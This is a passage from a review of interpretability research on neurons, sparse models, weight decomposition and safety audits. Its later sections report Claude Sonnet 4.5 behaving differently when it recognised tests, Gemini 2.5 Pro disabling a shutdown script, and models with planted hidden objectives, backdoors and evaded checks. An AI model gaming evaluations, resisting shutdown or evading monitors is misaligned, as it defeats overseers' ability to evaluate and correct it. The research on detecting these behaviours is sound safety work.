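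The group also found reasons for caution about the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, but left a shared expert that is always on untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

Neurons in experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much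 less on which token is being processed.

The post's title goes further than its measurement supports, because counting the necessary neurons can't show whether each one has a single job. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. Their result is compatible with every neuron being perfectly readable, but it undermines the hope that sparsity alone will keep the work manageable as models grow, at least if the goal is to explain everything the model does on a token. A single behaviour can need far fewer neurons, such as the roughly 200 needed for subject-verb agreement.

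### From readable neurons to an algorithm

Even if Cammarata is right and someone has an accurate description of every neuron, a researcher studying the question about Dallas would still have 257 descriptions to interpret, along with the connections between them. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they see a need for better ways to group them. They also had to keep about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness on subject-verb agreement.

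In the small network that learned modular addition, nearly all the neurons followed one formula, so researchers could replace hundreds of them with a few lines of mathematics. The neurons of a language model may each have a clear description without sharing a formula. If researchers have a list that includes neurons for Texas, for capitals and for words ending in "un", they can make predictions about the effect of suppressing one of them. They still have to find the rule by which the neurons produce "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland.

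The list may also change with the prompt, since Li and Subramani found little overlap between the neurons that seemed to matter in different examples of the same task.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares it to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about. The strongest version of his view, which he labels highly speculative, is that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. Data for trying this are becoming available. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models that November, along with 1.3 million explanations from the site's community.

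A circuit of MLP neurons also can't explain why an attention head attends where it does, because relevance patching holds the attention patterns fixed. Attribution graphs have the same limitation.

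## Training models or splitting weights to obtain simpler circuits

Even when each neuron is readable, there can be too many to make sense of, so some researchers train models whose computations are simpler from the start. Others split a trained model's weights into parts, so that each input needs only a few of them. Both approaches have produced simple circuits, but mostly in models far smaller than the ones people use.

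An early attempt changed the activation function of MLP neurons. In 2022, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the strongest neuron suppresses the others. With SoLU, more neurons seemed to respond to just one concept each, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But to keep that performance, the researchers had to add a normalisation step, which can magnify small activations again. Other features may therefore have survived as weak activity spread over many neurons, which someone examining one neuron at a time would miss.

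### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the weights instead. They trained Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

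The circuits in this study are much finer than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, a single coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or a single coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and pruned the model separately for each task. They used mask optimisation to choose which nodes to keep, with a gate on every node instead of every connection, and mean-ablated the rest. They sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

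### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the last position is always about the same, so the head attends to the opening mark.
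3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and so copies the type of mark to the last position.
4. There, a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

This account explains why the head attends where it does, which an attribution graph does not. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues hope that someone could find such a circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

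They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models (with no restriction on their weights) of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models may use a similar method, though other methods could fail in the same way.

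### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Keeping fewer weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not extend these gains beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes that as the range in which the method works.

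Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100, the units built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it can't eliminate it. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

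### Circuits that pruning creates

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the results were weaker on the third. But several tests suggested that pruning can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use.

The clearest test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would learn this rule from ordinary text, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the correct word more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

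In another task, the model reads about two people and must choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right on 81% of prompts about two people of the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first person. Yet many pruning runs found only circuits that chose the opposite of the second person's gender, which gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender.

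These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes a model's real computations simpler. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The quotation-mark circuit has better support than a pruning score, because Gao and colleagues tested their descriptions of its nodes by activation patching. They acknowledge, though, that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing.

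One way to avoid pruning is to study each weight on ordinary text without choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model wrote a short Python test to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They accepted the test if restoring the weight only where the test was true repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

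On new text, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, even without pruning. But most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still failed, and a description that passes specifies when a weight matters, not what it computes.

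### From a sparse model to an existing one

Circuits found in a sparse model explain only that model unless researchers can connect it to one that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to do this with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They placed a bridge before every attention and MLP block and trained the bridges together with the sparse model. A run could then start in one model and finish in the other, and training pushed these mixed runs to match the dense model's predictions.

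To test the bridges, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark to its value for a single mark, and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect on a task where the model decides whether a line of code ends in a colon.

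The edits show that the sparse model can help locate a signal that controls the dense model's answer. The dense model may still compute that signal by different steps, since the bridges only have to match activations at certain points. The dense model also had just four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

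Another option is to make an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that each position attends to fewer others, while preserving the model's original loss. The circuits that explain most of the model's behaviour become orders of magnitude smaller, and tracing the causes of attention becomes practical. This method comes closer to explaining a model people could use, but it mainly simplifies attention patterns and leaves the MLP blocks as dense as before. The paper also warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

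### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and looks for simple parts that add up to its weights. Most of the parts should be unnecessary on any one input. For example, in the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. It could be split into five matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is active, encoding it needs only one of these matrices. A standard matrix factorisation such as singular value decomposition would give at most two parts, each a mixture of features.

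*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, adds up the few that matter most, and runs the model again with only those. Training adjusts the parts until this second run gives the same output as the original model. But every part is as large as the whole model, so storing 1,000 parts takes 1,000 times the memory.

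*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads how far the input x points along v_c and writes that amount in the direction u_c. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token position, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies each part by a random number between g_c and 1. A part with g_c = 0 may therefore shrink by any amount or vanish, while one with g_c = 1 has to stay intact. In outline, training minimises

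change in the model's output + λ Σ g_cᵖ

where p is a positive constant. The second term pushes the procedure to treat as few parts as possible as necessary.

Removing parts in random combinations guards against a mistake that pruning can make. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a pruning method that only tests removing them together could discard two parts that matter. Random combinations will sometimes remove only one of them, which changes the logit by 3. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that such cancellation might explain the misleading circuits.

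These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms that use superposition or span several components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to Transformers and found the induction heads in a model trained only on a toy induction task.

### A whole language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a full language model this way. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and split all its non-embedding weight matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters. Their method, VPD, also searches for the combination of parts whose removal does the most damage and trains the parts to withstand that removal.

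The result was about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 necessary at each token position. Many responded to a recognisable kind of input. The parts in attention layers often spanned several heads, and pairs of them could be used to explain why the model attends to a token. For example, one pair detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the parts to manually change how the model predicts words for emotions.

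Keeping only the necessary parts reproduces the model less well. The last column compares each version with the original model partway through its training.

| Parts used | Loss | Share of training needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts rated above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

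So a researcher who understood every part rated as necessary would understand a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. A longer search for damaging removals also broke the decomposition completely. Bushnaq and colleagues note that perfect resistance to such removals isn't the goal, but they have no exact standard for how much is enough.

When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objective. The better reason to prefer parameter decomposition is that it describes the model's own weights, so a researcher can edit a part directly.

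### Reaching larger models

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by finding only the parts of a model needed for a chosen set of data. This would suit someone investigating one behaviour, but it does not describe the whole model.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits the weights of Qwen-3-8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model Bushnaq and colleagues split. The method ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations, like those a sparse autoencoder would find, and trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output. VPD instead learns from the model's final predictions, which give a weaker signal about each matrix as the number of layers grows.

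They tested whether a language model could tell which of five texts did not activate a given part. For a matrix in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their parts. With VPD's parts it chose correctly 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In the name-choosing circuit of GPT-2 small, they also found parts that matched known roles, such as detecting a repeated name.

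However, the method drops VPD's requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or harmful effects. Their main comparison also covers only one weight matrix in each of three models, which in Qwen-3-8B is the output matrix of one attention layer. The largest language model that researchers have fully decomposed still seems to be the 67-million-parameter one, about half the size of GPT-2 small. To explain Qwen-3-8B in the same sense, researchers would have to decompose its other matrices too, and show that the parts still reproduce the model's behaviour when they replace all the original weights at once.

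## Full reverse engineering or partial understanding

So far, researchers have completely decomposed only models smaller than GPT-2 small, and they disagree about whether to keep pursuing full explanations of the models people use. Some see partial understanding as a step toward full explanations. Others think it is enough, and a few critics doubt that large models have explanations a person could follow.

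### The case for complete explanations

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the work on superposition as a foundation for everything else. He hoped that once researchers had overcome superposition, they could turn to the other difficulties, especially scale. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, gives a reason to find every feature and not just the important ones. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could begin to argue that the model has no dangerous mechanisms of certain kinds.

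A year later, Olah doubted that such a list was within reach. His team had extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he noted that these included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as his team extracted, or more than a billion. He called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks. They might be the vast majority, although each matters less because it is rarely active. Unless someone finds a far more efficient method, it may be impossible to extract features rarer than some threshold.

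Olah was still optimistic about the other obstacles, because researchers could work on many of them in parallel. If neurons are the right units, as Cammarata believes, then no unit can be missing from the list, because researchers know how many neurons there are. But a neuron can still have a rare use that nobody has noticed.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse Transformers, argued for continuing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Behaviour alone may not reveal why a model acts well. It might share its developers' aims, or it might be "scheming", which means cooperating only until it can pursue other aims. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values at a time teaches a programmer little per attempt. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current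 ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards this goal without an exact definition of full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers can't use those versions to tell which of two failing methods is closer to success. They have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao sees an incentive problem with this, since a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit.

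As evidence of progress, he compares the sparse models' circuits with the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and doesn't explain the MLP blocks. The sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Their circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, so the replacements could not preserve information that the task's prompts have in common.

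However, OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits, and Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He does not expect the sparse method to reach leading models, but he thinks patterns found in a small model could help researchers interpret the next one.

### Judging methods by measurable tasks

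The interpretability team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that progress towards that goal, including the team's own, was disappointing. He adds that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

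The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a test on current models whose result would count as progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only when these fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Lindsey's team weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers use to change behaviour, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers could therefore show that the 0% score was misleading without needing to know how the model recognises a test. The 8% figure is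 not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the vector only partly removed the effect of test recognition and may have changed other things too.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering on this problem, even though the team had spent much of 2024 improving how well its autoencoders reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the team could not tell how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. It learned more from practical tests, where the autoencoders often did poorly.

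The team conducted another investigation without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The prompt change matters because it tested this explanation, and written reasoning can be wrong about the computation behind it. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when its attribution graph contained no such step.

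Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A commenter on the post objected more broadly that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to specify the uses of their theories in advance. The DeepMind researchers concede that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. They disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They would also welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse engineering if it outperformed simpler ones on an important task.

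### Whether a large model has a short explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the goal of reverse engineering models. They were partly responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work in the field. They observe that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people would like an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if so short a description captured the model's behaviour, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules.

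This is a strong argument against a short summary of an entire model. It is weaker against a long explanation that people consult in parts, like the tables that Elhage and colleagues compared to a database. A large model may also retrieve a very large number of facts by a simple method, which could be described briefly even though the facts could not. How much a mechanism can be compressed seems to vary with the behaviour. Modular addition in a small network compressed well, but arithmetic in large language models may not.

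Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive when they argue that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. They point out that dangerous failures often occur in exceptional cases. Gao's standard of full understanding would have to include those cases.

They also describe the field's returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers, and a neuron in BERT, an early language model, whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Another is the study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which took months and explained only part of the behaviour. The list is somewhat unfair to reverse engineering, because saliency maps were never meant to recover an algorithm. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counters with practical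 gains, including better state space models, an alternative to Transformers, that followed from the discovery of induction heads. That discovery helped engineers even though it didn't fully explain any large model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them directly. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example, so its success supports their choice of method as well as Nanda's emphasis on measurable tasks.

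### What the unexplained part could contain

A guarantee about a model has to cover everything the model might do. Explaining most of a model therefore can't guarantee, for example, that no prompt will make it sabotage its developers' work, because the unexplained part might cause the sabotage.

Such an exception would barely change the usual measures of completeness. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out of the explanation raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, or 0.00025% for a model with a loss of 2. Removing the weakest neuron activations in Goodfire's study raised the loss by 2.9%, and researchers reasonably took that as a sign that they had removed little.

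Even a correct label for every neuron might not be enough to understand a model fully, because the model can respond to a combination of neurons in ways that their separate labels would not suggest. Hindustan Times reports a fanciful example from Nanda in which a neuron for pointed objects, when active together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. Examining each pair for one second would take about 1,500 years, not counting groups of three or more.

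A combination matters only if later components respond to it, so researchers could start with an action they want to rule out and trace its possible causes backwards through the weights. This would eliminate many pairs, but the response may be spread over many later neurons that each react only slightly.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that to answer even a narrow question with certainty, a researcher must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer. Gross and colleagues faced a strict form of the same problem in their proofs about tiny models.

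Nanda reaches a similar conclusion in an interview on the race to read AI minds. He does not think it is realistic to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, though he thinks interpretability has already been useful for safety.

The remaining uses mostly depend on finding something rather than proving its absence. To show that a model has a hidden objective, an auditor needs to find one mechanism and confirm by experiment that it affects behaviour. That finding holds even if the auditor doesn't understand the rest of the model. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that audits detect three quarters of these and raise no false alarms. Of the 925 models that pass, 25 still have a hidden objective, so passing lowers the risk from 10% to 2.7%. But this calculation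 needs a detection rate, which researchers can measure only on objectives they already know about.

Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers need a portfolio of different checks. Two checks that each miss a quarter of hidden objectives would together miss about 6% if their failures were independent. But if an objective depends on something neither check examines, adding the second check doesn't help catch it.

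A check can also stop working if developers train a model until it passes, because the training may teach the model to produce activations that the check does not recognise. Another commenter on Gao's essay therefore expects partial methods to reach a limit. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it could let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal. This seems the best reason to continue ambitious work even if guarantees never become possible.

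### Audits with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Like the model Lindsey and colleagues studied, this one had learned to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of chatbots. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data.

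This is good evidence that more access helps auditors. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams could also search the training data, where the flaws were described in plain text. An auditor of a real model may have far more data to search and no reason to expect a document that explains the problem.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. On an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used these descriptions did better than agents with baseline tools, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

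The same team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written that it suspected one. But training rewards a description only for how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it, so a plausible description may be false. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means, such as changing the prompt. The descriptions also cover only what an activation contains, not how the model computed it.

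### Neurons as detectors and controls

Most such tools require a second network or labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether a model's own MLP neurons could do similar work without either. An AI agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and their contribution to the model's output.

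The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them most useful for detecting new kinds of harm that nobody has labelled examples of yet. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Choosing neurons requires looking at what they write as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" in response to two prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The two prompts have little in common, and the neuron's automatic description, based on when it activates, does not mention the name. An auditor who relied on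 that description would miss the neuron's effect. In about 99% or more of the cases they sampled, a neuron did not contribute two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for someone who wants to use neurons, but a sample can't rule out the rare combinations that a guarantee would have to cover.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model, including backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger). It narrows the search considerably because fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons already had. But it requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, and an auditor may not have one if the behaviour arose during the original training.

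Shone and Dunlap's study of "unlearning" shows that even a partial understanding of a model's mechanism can correct a conclusion drawn from its behaviour. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity, and developers usually judge them by how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They could not have distinguished the two from the drop in accuracy alone, but they did not need to explain the whole model to do so.

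### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

A circuit usually explains the prediction of one next token. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens of intermediate text before they answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an explanation predicted each token with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would predict 1,000 tokens in a row correctly only about 0.004% of the time. An exact match is too strict a standard, because many differences in wording don't affect the answer. But it is also hard to understand the reasoning as a whole from a thousand separate circuits.

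In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences instead. To measure the importance of one sentence in a model's solution to a maths problem, they cut the text off just before it and had the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer. They repeated this many times, kept the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning, and compared the answers with those from runs that kept the original. In a hypothetical case where the model answers correctly in 80% of runs with the original sentence and 30% without it, the sentence strongly affects the result.

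The sentences with the largest effects tended to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step, while sentences that carried out a calculation usually mattered less. Because the model writes the replacements itself, they avoid the unnatural activations that many patches create. However, this method has its own version of the self-repair problem, because a model may work out a missing step again later, in which case the sentence gets a low score even if the original solution relied on it.

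The researchers also studied how later sentences use earlier ones. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few important sentences. They then blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on what followed, which produced a map of which sentences influence which others. The map does not explain how the model came to reconsider a step, what its features represented at that point, or how its layers turned a plan into the next calculation. Attribution graphs could address some of this, but only for one token at a time.

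Replacing a sentence also changes the keys and values that a Transformer caches at each position for later positions to attend to. These vectors may contain intermediate results that do not appear in the text. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) examines models in which this is unavoidable, because they carry out intermediate steps as vectors and write no reasoning.

Their test is an interchange intervention on parts of the cache. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 + 8 = 13. In another problem, 11 red balls remain after the gift. If the researchers insert the part of the cache that carries this number into the run on the first problem, the answer should change to 11 + 8 = 19.

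In a model based on GPT-2, swapping only the values stored during the hidden steps produced the expected answer more than 99% of the time. Swapping only the keys, or only the current residual vector, had much weaker effects. Replacing the same values with ones from an unrelated problem left the original answer as the model's top prediction in only 21% of cases. The stored values were therefore both sufficient and necessary for this arithmetic.

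The result did not carry over to models with 8 billion parameters. Swapping the hidden steps in these models had no effect, while swapping the keys and values stored for the prompt changed the answer at least 97% of the time. The models could do the tasks and also ran through the hidden steps, but they seem to get the information they need from the prompt when they answer. Ding and colleagues used short artificial problems because they needed to know the correct answer after every swap. Even for the GPT-2 model, their test shows where an intermediate result is stored but not how the model calculated it.
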